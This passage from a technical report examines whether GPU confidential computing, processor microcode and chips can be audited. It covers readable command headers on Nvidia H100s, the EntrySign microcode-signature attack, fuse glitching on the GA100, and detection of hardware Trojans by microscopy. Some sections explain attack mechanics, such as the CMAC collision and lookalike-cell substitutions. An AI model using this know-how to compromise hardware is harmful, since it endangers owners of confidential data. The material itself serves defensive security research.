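| Dumps of shared memory | What the host can read | The contents of encrypted messages |
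| Patents, talks and forum posts | What Nvidia designed the components to do | Whether the finished chip works that way |

The modified drivers and the memory dumps were most useful together, because the researchers could use the drivers to capture each message before encryption and then check the dumps to see how much of it remained readable afterwards.

The test server had two AMD processors and eight H100s, but its version of confidential mode allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. The team tested two driver versions.

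### The register scan

Registers are small storage locations that control a device and report its status. On an ordinary server, the host can read and change the GPU's registers through a 16-megabyte range of addresses called BAR0. In confidential mode, a firewall in the GPU blocks most of this range but leaves some registers accessible so that the host can still manage the GPU. Nvidia doesn't publish a list of the accessible registers.

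Gu, Valdez and colleagues wrote a program that reads the whole range four bytes at a time, which takes 4,194,304 reads. They ran it in both modes:

| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall hides a great deal, since the number of fields with a non-zero value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. But a zero could mean that there is no register at that address, that the firewall is hiding the register's contents, or that the host can read the register and it contains zero. The GPU returned zero for almost everything in confidential mode, whereas in ordinary mode it returned an error code for four-fifths of the addresses, which distinguished them from registers containing zero.

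In their conference slides, Gu, Valdez and colleagues say the firewall hides 99.78% of control registers. This overstates the result, because most of the addresses counted as hidden also returned errors in ordinary mode, and many may not contain a register at all.

No public documentation explains what most of the 1,042 remaining fields mean. Some may hold harmless facts such as a model number, and others may change with the customer's work. An auditor could look for fields that change by reading them repeatedly while the confidential machine ran different programs, but the published scan compared only the two modes. It also didn't test whether the host can write to any of the registers. The researchers asked Nvidia what the exposed registers do and why the host needs them.

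### Readable headers on encrypted commands

The team identified six paths that carry data between the confidential machine and the GPU, and examined what the host could read or alter on each. The team did not recover a customer's data in any of the experiments.

One path carries management commands from the driver to the GSP through a queue in shared memory. The researchers extracted the codes for 1,588 command types from Nvidia's software development kit and used them to label the commands they had recorded. They could do this because they controlled the driver. The driver encrypts the content of each command before putting it in the queue, so a malicious host can't do the same.

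However, the driver leaves the header of each command in plain text, including the sequence number, checksum and number of queue elements. According to the researchers, a command with more than one element is so distinctive that an attacker can infer its type with high accuracy.

The memory dumps also contained a readable table of 129 addresses. The first is the table's own address, which lets an attacker find the table among the millions of pages in the machine's memory. The rest are the addresses of two queues, one for commands and one for replies, each with a header and 63 elements. With these, the attacker can locate the queues and watch as the driver sends commands and the GSP replies.

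The host can also change the markers that show which command comes next. It can't forge a command without the key, but the researchers think the host could potentially make the GSP skip commands, repeat them or process them out of order. They did not demonstrate such an attack.

### Transfer sizes and memory errors

In confidential mode, the driver can't write directly to the GPU's protected memory, so it sends the GSP commands to move small pieces of data. The team logged 4,394 of these transfers over the lifetime of one virtual machine, 453 of them reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because handling the command took most of that time. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took considerably longer. A host that can time the commands may therefore be able to tell large transfers from small ones.

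This is a small leak. If the host learns only whether each transfer was large or small, it gains at most one bit per transfer, or about 550 bytes from the whole log. Large data sets and model weights also travel by another path. The order and timing of the transfers could reveal more about what the machine is doing, but the researchers recorded the times inside the driver. A host would have to estimate them from changes in the queue, probably with more noise.

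Another path carries reports of memory errors, which occur when a program on the GPU uses an invalid address. The researchers wrote a program that caused such errors and followed the reports through the drivers. The GSP encrypts each report, but the host can still read, through BAR0, a pointer that advances with every new report. So at least one readable register changes with the customer's activity.

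The researchers consider the risk low because errors are rare. That is reasonable for a side channel, but a malicious program inside the confidential machine could deliberately cause errors and use the pointer as a covert channel to the host. The researchers did not test this.

### Unprotected completion signals

Unified memory uses a more complex path. The driver first sends signed commands to SEC2, which sets up 16 pairs of protected channels. The driver then encrypts each command and sends it through one of these channels, and the GPU decrypts it inside protected memory. The team found no exposed command data in the protected channels.

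The set-up channel has weaker protection. Its commands are readable, though they contain no secrets. The pointers to SEC2's next command are unprotected, as are the channel's semaphores, which are counters in shared memory that SEC2 updates when it finishes a task. A malicious host might direct SEC2 to different commands, but SEC2 should reject any that lack a valid signature. The 2025 version of *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* classed this attack as denial of service, which Nvidia doesn't promise to prevent. The 2026 version treats it as a partial loss of integrity.

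SEC2 also overwrites memory with zeros after a program frees it, so that nobody can read the old data. The driver signs the wipe commands but doesn't encrypt them, so the host can see when wiping takes place. SEC2 again reports completion through unprotected semaphores. In principle, a malicious host could alter one so that the driver treats a wipe as finished when it isn't.

In a post about the H100, Nvidia says that confidential mode encrypts command buffers, synchronization signals, error data and other internal driver data to prevent side-channel attacks. The audit supports this claim for most of the observable data, but not for SEC2's semaphores or the headers of commands to the GSP.

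### The path that carries the model

The CUDA path carries the customer's data, the model's weights, the compute kernels and the settings for launching each kernel. This path matters most to anyone running an AI model, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues had to mark both its confidentiality and its integrity as unknown.

Using a modified OpenSSL library, the researchers found that CUDA retrieves session keys for both the copy engines and SEC2. But CUDA prepares each kernel launch itself, with little contact with the open drivers, so they couldn't trace the rest of the process. They could only reason about what the software should do, such as encrypting a kernel's settings and letting the GPU decrypt them inside protected memory, instead of writing them across the PCIe link in plain text.

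Nvidia says it encrypts and signs all compute kernels and command buffers before they cross the link between the CPU and GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports a related measurement on a newer generation of GPUs. While a program copied 8.25 gibibytes from the GPU to the CPU, a probe in OpenSSL recorded 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 gibibytes. This is good evidence that the GPU encrypts bulk data, but it doesn't show how CUDA protects the settings for each kernel.

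### Proposed fixes

Gu, Valdez and colleagues recommend that Nvidia encrypt the command headers and queue markers, and protect SEC2's pointers and semaphores. To hide transfer sizes, they suggest making every command take the same time or adding random delays. They reported all their findings to Nvidia's security response team but don't mention a reply.

Newer drivers already contain a separate pair of keys for memory-wiping commands. One key signs the commands. The other is unused, but the researchers speculate that Nvidia may later use it to encrypt them.

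A more thorough solution, called Trusted I/O, would remove the need for staging buffers by letting the GPU read and write the confidential machine's private memory directly, with hardware encrypting the PCIe link. Linux gained initial support for link encryption in February 2026. But *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, from August 2026, found that Blackwell GPUs still used staging buffers and an encrypted command channel to the GSP, although they encrypt NVLink traffic. The study measured performance and did not examine whether the command headers are still readable.

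### What attestation proves

Before sending data to a GPU, the confidential machine should check that it is a genuine Nvidia product running approved firmware. The process has four steps:

1. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU. A chain of five certificates links the key that signs the GPU's reports to this device key and then to Nvidia's root certificate.
2. A program called a verifier checks the chain and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a compromised driver can't substitute a false one.
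3. The GPU sends a signed report with 64 measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings. It derives the signing key from its built-in secret and measurements of its firmware.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values. Nvidia generates these values when it builds its drivers and firmware, and distributes them from its own server.

A matching hash shows that the GPU is running firmware that Nvidia approved, but not what the firmware does. If Nvidia approved firmware with a hidden leak, that firmware would still match its reference value. Attestation also gives no warning of the readable headers and unprotected semaphores, because they are part of the normal design of Nvidia's system.

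The reference files also give the measurements generic names such as "Measurement_1", which don't show what each one covers. To check the firmware's behaviour, an auditor would need its source code and evidence that Nvidia built the installed firmware from that source (binary equivalence).

GPU attestation doesn't cover Nvidia's driver either. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reports that the check still passed with a modified driver loaded. According to the reply, the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself. This helps auditors who want to modify the driver, but the driver has the session keys, so a malicious driver could leak them. Customers have to verify the driver through the CPU's attestation of their virtual machine. Intel (2026) offers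 a service that checks the CPU and the GPU together.

### Physical attacks on attestation

In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a server can defeat the CPU's part of this check. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built for less than $1,000, that records the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers exploited a regularity in the encryption to extract a key that let them sign false attestation reports for Intel processors. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker also has to compromise the operating-system kernel, which would be easy for a dishonest operator.

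The attack also undermined GPU attestation, although the extracted keys were Intel's, not Nvidia's. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, ran GPU workloads without protection, and still passed the check. The GPU's report showed only that a genuine, correctly configured GPU existed somewhere. The customer still needed a trustworthy confidential machine to confirm that this GPU was running the workload.

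Intel (2025) responded that such physical attacks remain out of scope for its products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Nvidia's post about the H100 lists physical attacks among the threats that confidential mode helps counter, but the GPU depends on a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor.

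Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future, because Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through a microcode update. Some services have responded by also checking that the hardware is in a trusted data centre.

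## Processor microcode read after its protection failed

Nvidia's customers can check which signed firmware a GPU is running, but they can't read it. The same is true of microcode for owners of AMD and Intel processors. Outside researchers have read some of that microcode, mostly by exploiting weak protection or security flaws that the vendors later fixed.

### What microcode does

A processor executes simple instructions, such as an addition, directly in hardware. For a complex instruction, it runs a short program of micro-ops, which it reads from permanent memory on the chip. Some of these programs contain more than 50 micro-ops, according to *CustomProcessingUnit* (Borrello, Easdon and colleagues, 2023).

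Nobody can alter the permanent memory after manufacture, so processors also have a small writable memory for corrections. An update puts new micro-ops there and enters addresses in match registers. When the processor reaches one of those addresses in permanent memory, it switches to the new code. On Goldmont, a design in Intel's low-power Atom family, the instruction that supplies random numbers begins at address 0x0428. Borrello and colleagues redirected this address to their own code, and the instruction returned the text "Hello World!" instead of a random number. The writable memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the BIOS or the operating system must reload the update at every start.

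Vendors now sign and encrypt their microcode updates. Signing prevents anyone else from loading microcode of their own, which could undermine every program on the machine. Encryption prevents outsiders from reading the vendor's code, which protects trade secrets and makes it harder to work out which flaw an update repairs.

### Why an audit of software would miss a leak in microcode

*Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues, 2017) uses libsodium, an encryption library designed to take the same time whatever the secret key, to demonstrate the problem. The researchers changed the microcode of a shift instruction that the library uses, so that it runs more slowly when the number to be shifted has a particular value. That number depends partly on the private key and partly on data that an attacker can send, so the delays can reveal information about the key.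 An auditor would find nothing wrong in the library's source code or compiled instructions.

Random testing is unlikely to help. Another of Koppe and colleagues' Trojans changes the division instruction only when two 32-bit registers contain particular values, which random values match with a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁴. Even if each of the roughly 20 billion measurements in Revizor's campaign had included a division of random values, the chance of triggering the Trojan would have been about one in a billion. An attacker who knows the values can trigger it at will, and Koppe and colleagues did so from a web page in Firefox.

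### Older AMD processors

AMD's K8 and K10 processors, released between 2003 and 2013, accepted any microcode update with a valid checksum. AMD scrambled the contents of its updates but did not sign them, whereas Intel had signed its updates since 1995. Koppe and colleagues could therefore load their own updates once they had worked out the language the microcode was written in.

The researchers first worked out which addresses in permanent memory belonged to which instruction. They wrote an update that always crashed the processor, attached it to one address at a time and ran an instruction. If the processor crashed, the instruction used that address. Next, they changed individual bits of the micro-ops and recorded how the results changed. Each of their three test computers could run 190 tests a minute, not counting a 12-second restart after each crash.

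They also dissolved the package of one processor in acid, polished away the upper layers of the chip and photographed the permanent memory with an electron microscope. Each bit appears as a tiny metal connection on the left or right of its cell. This method doesn't depend on a security flaw, but it destroys the chip.

The team's software eventually recognised about 40% of the instructions in AMD's existing updates. That was enough to write working Trojans, but not to rule out a hidden function in AMD's own code. AMD began protecting its updates with strong cryptography in 2011, and the researchers could not decrypt the updates for newer processors.

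### Intel's debugging mode and two hidden instructions

Researchers next gained access through Intel's Management Engine, a separate controller inside the company's chips. Maxim Goryachy and Mark Ermolov had found a flaw that let them run their own code on it. Intel fixed the flaw, but anyone with the chip could reinstall the older firmware. According to Packet Storm's *Researchers Extract Secret Key Used To Encrypt Intel CPU Code*, in 2020 they and Dmitry Sklyarov used the flaw to enter Red Unlock, a debugging mode for Intel's engineers. They copied Goldmont's permanent microcode, worked out its language and found the key that decrypts updates. They did not find the private key that Intel uses to sign updates, which Intel says is not on the chip.

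They also found two undocumented instructions, which they named udbgrd and udbgwr. *Undocumented x86 instructions to control the CPU at the microarchitecture level* (Ermolov, Sklyarov and Goryachy, 2022) explains that udbgrd reads the processor's internal state and udbgwr changes it. On an unlocked chip, the pair can completely bypass memory protection and redefine other instructions. The microcode first checks two bits that show whether the chip is unlocked. If the chip is locked, the processor reports the same error as for an instruction that doesn't exist.

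This makes such instructions hard to find from outside. In *Breaking The x86 Instruction Set* (2017), Domas set out to search automatically for every hidden instruction. In *InstrSem* (2026), Hetterich, Thomas and colleagues go further and infer what an undocumented instruction does from the results of running it, which requires no security flaw. But such tools have little to analyse when an instruction returns only an error. Event counters can provide more evidence. Borrello and colleagues cite a study that used these counters to infer that the two instructions exist on other Intel designs.

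Ermolov and colleagues assume that Intel created the instructions for its own engineers, and the lock is consistent with this. They still consider Red Unlock unacceptable in products on sale, because security software could not detect malicious code at this level.

### An audit of Intel's update routine

Borrello and colleagues used this access to build a decompiler, which turns microcode into a more readable form, and a tracer, which records the micro-ops that an instruction executes. They used these tools for the first public, independent security analysis of the routine that installs Goldmont's updates.

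The tracer has to run an instruction many times, but a successful update would have overwritten the tracer. The researchers therefore needed an update that failed as late as possible. They corrupted one byte at a time and measured how long the processor took to reject each update. Corrupting a byte in the signature led to the slowest rejection, so the processor ran almost the entire update routine before that update failed.

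The trace showed four main steps:

1. The processor copies the update into protected memory and checks that it is for the right model and has no lower a security version than the current one.
2. It compares a hash of the public key supplied with the update against a stored value.
3. It combines a stored secret with a number from the update to produce the decryption key, and decrypts the update.
4. It checks the signature and installs the update.

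The researchers looked for weaknesses at each step. Exploiting the known flaws in the cipher, RC4, takes more than a million encrypted messages, and a well-known collection contains only 453 Intel updates. The routine uses the update's stated length before verifying it, but rejects lengths outside a fixed range. Other processor cores can't reach the protected memory, which appears to be part of the second-level cache. The researchers mapped another device's registers over this memory and obtained fragments of a decrypted update, but they could not read the whole update or make the processor accept a modified one.

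The results support Intel's claim that outsiders can't load unsigned microcode on a locked Goldmont chip. But the analysis covered the update routine, not the microcode for every instruction, and it doesn't show that newer Intel processors are equally secure.

The same access let the researchers close a timing channel by rewriting the division instruction so that it always took the same time. The new version ran about 1.6 times as fast as the best constant-time software division.

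### EntrySign

In September 2024, researchers at Google told AMD that they could load their own microcode on its Zen processors through a flaw they called EntrySign. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes their explanation.

A signature covers a short hash of an update, not the update itself. The system is therefore secure only if nobody can produce a second update with the same hash. AMD calculated its hashes with CMAC, a function for authenticating messages between parties who share a secret key. CMAC divides a message into blocks M₁, M₂ and so on, and combines each block with the result so far:

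Cᵢ = E(Mᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁),

where E is encryption with the secret key. (The last block includes an extra value, which doesn't affect the argument.) Suppose an attacker who knows the key writes some malicious blocks, and the result so far is D. The attacker then adds a correcting block:

X = Mᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ D.

The next result is E(X ⊕ D). The two Ds cancel, which leaves E(Mᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁) = Cᵢ, as in AMD's genuine update. If the remaining blocks are the same as AMD's, the final hash is the same, and AMD's signature is valid for the malicious update.

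Every Zen processor needs the CMAC key to check updates, so anyone who extracts it from one chip can attack all the others that use it. The Google team found that an old Zen 1 processor used an example key printed in a US government standard. AMD kept the same key until at least Zen 4. The team used this key to create new public keys that the processor accepted as AMD's.

An update published as a demonstration made the random-number instruction always return 4. It also marked the number as invalid, so properly written software would ignore it (Openwall, 2025).

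An attacker needs administrator rights to load microcode, so the flaw is most serious for confidential virtual machines, which are meant to keep out even administrators. AMD rated the severity at 7.2 out of 10 and added a way for customers to confirm the fix through attestation. A security notice on MiTAC Computing's website says AMD had received no reports of real attacks. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected and warns that operating-system updates alone can't fully fix the problem. Owners also need a new BIOS from the computer's manufacturer.

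EntrySign also let researchers study these processors by loading test code. Kollenda, who had also worked on the 2017 study, presented tools for writing and testing microcode on them in a December 2025 talk, *The Angry Path to Zen*. Kollenda and colleagues photographed the permanent memory of a Zen 1 chip with an electron microscope and could then follow some of its algorithms, including the one that decrypts updates. Much of the code remains unexplained, so this work can't yet rule out a hidden function.

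### Inspection that depends on a security flaw

AMD's fix replaced CMAC with a secure hash function. A second update ensures that the new check is in place before the main processor cores can load any microcode. A machine configured as AMD recommends therefore rejects a researcher's test code as well as an attacker's, so Kollenda and colleagues can't repeat their experiments on it. They work on machines without the fix, which nobody should use for confidential data.

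Even after a fix, researchers can study the microcode they have extracted, and the Goldmont key decrypts other updates for the same design. But they can't read the microcode of a new processor that has different keys and no known flaw.

Intel said that the Goldmont work did not expose customers to risk, and that the company's security doesn't depend on hiding what Red Unlock reveals. Encrypting updates can still help security, because an attacker who can read one may learn how to exploit the flaw it fixes on machines that haven't installed it. Ermolov replied that encryption is a form of security through obscurity, and that access to decrypted updates lets researchers check how Intel repairs its flaws. Koppe and colleagues complained that neither experts nor users could examine updates for accidental or deliberate faults.

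The risk to machines without the latest update is a better reason to delay publishing microcode than to keep it secret permanently. A vendor could publish the code of each update some months later and continue to sign updates, so outsiders could read microcode but not load their own. The vendor would have to give up some trade secrets, but secrecy also harms security. An outside reviewer with access to AMD's checking routine and its key could have recognised the key from the public standard years before Google reported it.

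### Using emissions to test unread firmware

Fuzzing, or running a program with many varied inputs, can reveal faults without access to the code. It works better if the tester knows which inputs reach new parts of the program. This information is usually unavailable on a closed device, but *Fuzz'EMup* (Moradihaghighi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

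A probe beside the chip records a signal while the firmware processes each input. Two runs of the same code rarely take exactly the same time, so software stretches and compresses the recordings until similar patterns line up, then compares where those patterns occurred in the original recordings. If points 100, 200 and 300 in one recording match points 98, 198 and 298 in another, the difference stays at 2 and the firmware probably followed the same path. If the later points match 180 and 250 instead, the difference keeps growing, which suggests that the firmware took a different path. The tester keeps that input and varies it further.

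The researchers compared this method with choosing inputs to vary at random:

| Firmware | Instructions reached, random | Instructions reached, guided | Inputs needed to match random's final coverage, random | Inputs needed to match it, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS receiver | 3,693 | 3,733 | 566 | 171 |
| Motor controller | 6,063 | 6,126 | 39 | 21 |
| Machine-tool controller | 3,701 | 4,682 | 709 | 146 |
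| Soldering station | 6,839 | 6,995 | 164 | 110 |

Guidance always saved inputs, but it reached much more code only in the machine-tool controller. All four programs were open source and ran on the same simple chip, so the researchers could check the results in an emulator. A large processor or GPU would probably be harder to test because many components are active at once. The emissions also don't show what new code does, and a hidden function produces no signal until an input triggers it.

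### Changing the locked fuses of an Nvidia chip

In November 2026, a researcher who publishes as Kate found a way to change locked settings on the GA100, the chip in Nvidia's A100 GPU. Nvidia had also sold this chip in the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency mining card with most of its memory disabled. The settings are stored in 16,384 fuses, tiny connections that the manufacturer burns permanently. According to Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU*, an owner can read the fuses but normally can't burn more.

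OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed a circuit board with an $8 microcontroller, and Kate attached the board to the card's voltage control. During start-up, the board briefly disturbed the chip's power supply until the fuse controller accepted new settings. Nine of ten cards then had 80 gigabytes of working memory instead of 8, and the tenth had 64.

TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports Kate's explanation of the flaw. Nobody can restore a burned fuse, so burning more fuses should only restrict a chip further, but on the GA100 it can also remove restrictions. Kate told Nvidia before publishing, but the company can do little about cards it has already sold. Their owners will therefore probably keep this access, whereas AMD's fix removes the access that EntrySign gave researchers.

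The project restored memory and processing power and did not look for hidden channels. Controlling the fuses doesn't reveal what the firmware does, although it could help an auditor who needs a disabled feature. Because the fuses can be controlled, a second-hand card may no longer have Nvidia's original settings.

The cheap microcontroller and the AI-designed board suggest that this kind of work is getting easier, but one project can't show by how much. Kate also built on a June 2026 paper by Jon Pry about the GPU's security controller. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* describes an earlier software-only method, based on the same paper, that unlocked up to 64 gigabytes of VRAM. Kate's method still requires soldering and separate adjustments for each card, and unlocking one takes one to 48 hours.

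## Looking for added circuits in finished chips

Kollenda and colleagues photographed a chip's permanent memory to read its microcode. An auditor can also use an electron microscope to check whether a factory built the chip that its designers intended. Most companies that design chips don't own an advanced factory, so they send a separate manufacturer a layout file that describes the position of every transistor and wire. Somebody could alter that file on the way or at the factory to insert a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuits. The Trojan might disable the chip on command or leak secret data, and no software update can remove it.

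### Why tests rarely find a Trojan

Manufacturers test almost every chip before selling it, but they are looking for accidental defects such as broken wires. A Trojan can pass these tests by doing nothing until it receives a trigger.

A circuit could stay inactive until it receives one particular 64-bit value, much like Koppe and colleagues' division Trojan in microcode. A tester who tries a billion random values a second for a year has a 0.17% chance of finding the right one, and trying all 2⁶⁴ values in order would take 585 years. Testing a thousand chips in parallel would cut that to seven months, but the attacker could make the Trojan require two particular values in a row.

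The circuit that recognises the trigger can be tiny. Comparing 64 bits with a fixed value takes 63 two-input AND gates and some inverters, while even a small modern chip can contain more than a million logic cells.

### A blind test on four chips

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether microscope images can reveal such small changes. They used four chips that Moos had designed as a doctoral researcher, for which they also had the true layout files. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the team couldn't modify the finished chips, so Moos changed the layout files. The other researchers then had to find the differences between the files and the chips without knowing what or where they were.

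The logic in these chips consists of standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple operation such as AND. Filler cells, which perform no logic, occupy the gaps. Moos made ten changes to each layout file at random positions. Four imitated an added circuit by showing filler where the chip had a logic cell, and six imitated a replacement by showing the wrong type of logic cell. The 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells.

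The search had four steps:

1. **Preparation.** The cells are in the lowest layer of a chip, underneath the wiring. Delayering usually means removing the layers above one at a time, but the team worked from the back. They milled the chip and dissolved the remaining silicon with a chemical, which exposed the cells from below.
2. **Imaging.** An electron microscope took several thousand pictures, and software stitched them together.
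3. **Matching.** Stitching errors had distorted the combined image into a slight trapezoid. The researchers corrected this, laid the layout over the image and cut out a picture of each cell.
4. **Scoring.** Vias, the vertical metal connections in a cell, appear as bright spots. To find added cells, the software looked for vias where the layout showed filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each picture with a reference picture of the same cell type and flagged poor matches.

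| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
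| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replacements on the 28-nanometre chip. The software flagged 367 cells on that chip, and only seven were real changes, but a person could check all 367 by eye. Dust and debris affected 161 cells across the four chips. The detection rates are uncertain because each chip had only six replacements. An auditor who finds 61% of replacements on average would find all six about 5% of the time.

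### Cells that look the same

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the images to find out whether a better microscope would have solved the problem. They averaged up to 50 pictures of each cell type to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias:

similarity = matched vias / all vias in both cells.

Two types of OR cell, for example, had 16 vias between them, of which 12 matched, so their similarity was 0.75.

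The new method found all 24 replaced cells. It reduced false alarms to 30 on the 90-nanometre chip and 91 on the 28-nanometre chip. It produced over 5,000 false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip because it misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias.

But Moos had chosen the replacements at random, and an attacker could choose cells that look like the ones they replace. The 28-nanometre chip had five pairs of cell types with different functions and identical via patterns, and the 40- and 90-nanometre chips had one such pair each. Most of the pairs that looked very similar had opposite functions, such as an inverter, which reverses its input, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. Sharper pictures of the same features wouldn't distinguish cells whose vias are in the same places.

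Dorschel and colleagues showed what an attacker could do by altering layouts of Ibex, one of the open-source processors for which Reineke describes successful proofs. Replacing two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. A proof about the original design doesn't apply to a chip with these replacements. The researchers didn't manufacture the altered processors. A program that tried a forbidden operation would quickly expose the fault. A Trojan with a rare trigger would need many more replaced cells.

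Designers can avoid the problem by not using the lookalike cells. In the 28-nanometre design, excluding nine cell types increased the area by 0.013%. But the buyer of a finished chip can't make that choice. Dorschel and colleagues expect more lookalikes at smaller process sizes, although they examined only one 28-nanometre cell library.

### The true layout and a chip to destroy

This kind of audit depends on a trustworthy layout file, which vendors of commercial processors and GPUs don't publish. Even with the file, comparing it with the chip detects only changes made after the design was finished. If the vendor put a Trojan in the design, the chip and the layout will match.

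The auditor also has to destroy the chip and then argue that the others are the same. If a fraction f of the chips contain a Trojan and the auditor examines n at random, the chance of missing every altered chip is (1 − f)ⁿ, even with perfect detection. One chip is enough if the factory altered the master pattern for the whole production run, but if only 1% of the chips are altered, the auditor needs 299 to have a 95% chance of examining at least one of them. At 40 hours each, as for the 28-nanometre chip, that would take one microscope about 16 months, running continuously.

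Sampling offers little protection if someone swaps a single customer's chip during delivery, and labels don't help much either. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes microSD cards that were all labelled as the same Kingston product but had very different chips inside.

At the rates of the 28-nanometre test, a chip of 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of the largest GPUs, would take 3.4 years to image and produce about 300,000 false alarms. Specialised microscopes and better software would help, but the smaller features of current GPUs would make the work harder.

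### Infrared light through the back of a chip

Huang's IRIS method lets owners inspect the chip they will actually use, even after it is soldered to a circuit board. Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent to infrared at around 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. Ordinary digital cameras can detect some of this light once the owner removes their infrared-blocking filter. Huang shone 1,070-nanometre light through the back of a chip and photographed the reflections from the lowest layer of metal. The back must be exposed, as it is in many phone chips and in the flip-chip packages common for larger processors.

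Each pixel in the sharpest pictures covered about 1.1 micrometres, which is more than the height of a logic cell on a 28-nanometre chip (about 0.8 micrometres). IRIS can therefore show memory blocks and other large structures, but not what each cell does. According to bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, an automated version takes seconds per square millimetre. It has a reasonable chance of counting the individual logic cells on a 130-nanometre chip, and on a 22-nanometre chip it can show that any hidden logic amounts to no more than a couple of dozen extra flip-flops (one-bit storage circuits).

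Huang wants to combine IRIS with scan tests, which load patterns into a chip's registers and check the results. A Trojan could detect a scan test and imitate the unmodified circuit during the test, but this would require extra logic. If the test is complex enough, that logic should be large enough for IRIS to detect. However, vendors usually keep the test patterns secret and often disable the test circuits before selling the chip.

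bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) applies infrared inspection to the Baochip-1x, a 22-nanometre chip with partly open source code. The number of memory blocks in the images matched the code. This matters because a designer could hide several kilobytes of memory behind a secret sequence of commands, where software would be very unlikely to find it. Even a cheap infrared set-up would reveal an extra block, but someone at the factory might be able to squeeze an extra row into an existing one. That could hide a few dozen bytes, enough for a 256-bit encryption key. The published close-ups came from a much more expensive laser microscope, although home-made equipment can show many of the same details.

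### X-ray ptychography

X-ray ptychography can reveal much smaller features. A narrow beam scans the chip while a detector records how the X-rays scatter at each position. Software then calculates the structure that would produce those patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image that includes the wiring.

*High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes a resolution of 4 nanometres, which the team had achieved on part of a commercial chip from the 7-nanometre generation. *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) cites the same figure. Collecting the data for the image took 40 hours, according to *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (Fattaruso). A brighter beam could in theory reduce this to one hour.

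Imaging a whole chip is still far from practical. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers mounted a complete 16-nanometre chip and took about two days to image a circle 40 micrometres across at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. At that rate, covering one square millimetre would take roughly 800 circles and more than four years. Thick samples are also harder to image at finer resolutions, because the depth that stays in focus shrinks with the square of the resolution. Aidukas and colleagues developed a way to extend this depth at least tenfold, but they say that X-ray methods are still too slow for large-scale inspection.

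The method also needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports progress on a laboratory instrument, but says the industry has no great option for fast, non-destructive, in-house imaging at resolutions below 500 nanometres. Even at a synchrotron, the chip doesn't always stay intact. *BeST* (2026) reports thinning a 40-nanometre microcontroller from the back before scanning it.

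| Method | Smallest visible features | Speed | Effect on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | Vias in single cells at 28 nm | About 37 hours per mm² at 28 nm | Destroys it |
| IRIS | About 1 micrometre | Seconds per mm² | None |
| X-ray ptychography | 4 nm | 40 hours for a very small sample | Can be none, but researchers often cut or thin the chip |

None of these experiments shows that an auditor can find a Trojan in a whole chip made with a current process. The Trojan-detection tests went no smaller than 28 nanometres. The X-ray studies imaged smaller structures but did not show that researchers can check millions of cells against a layout.

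### Trojans in the doping

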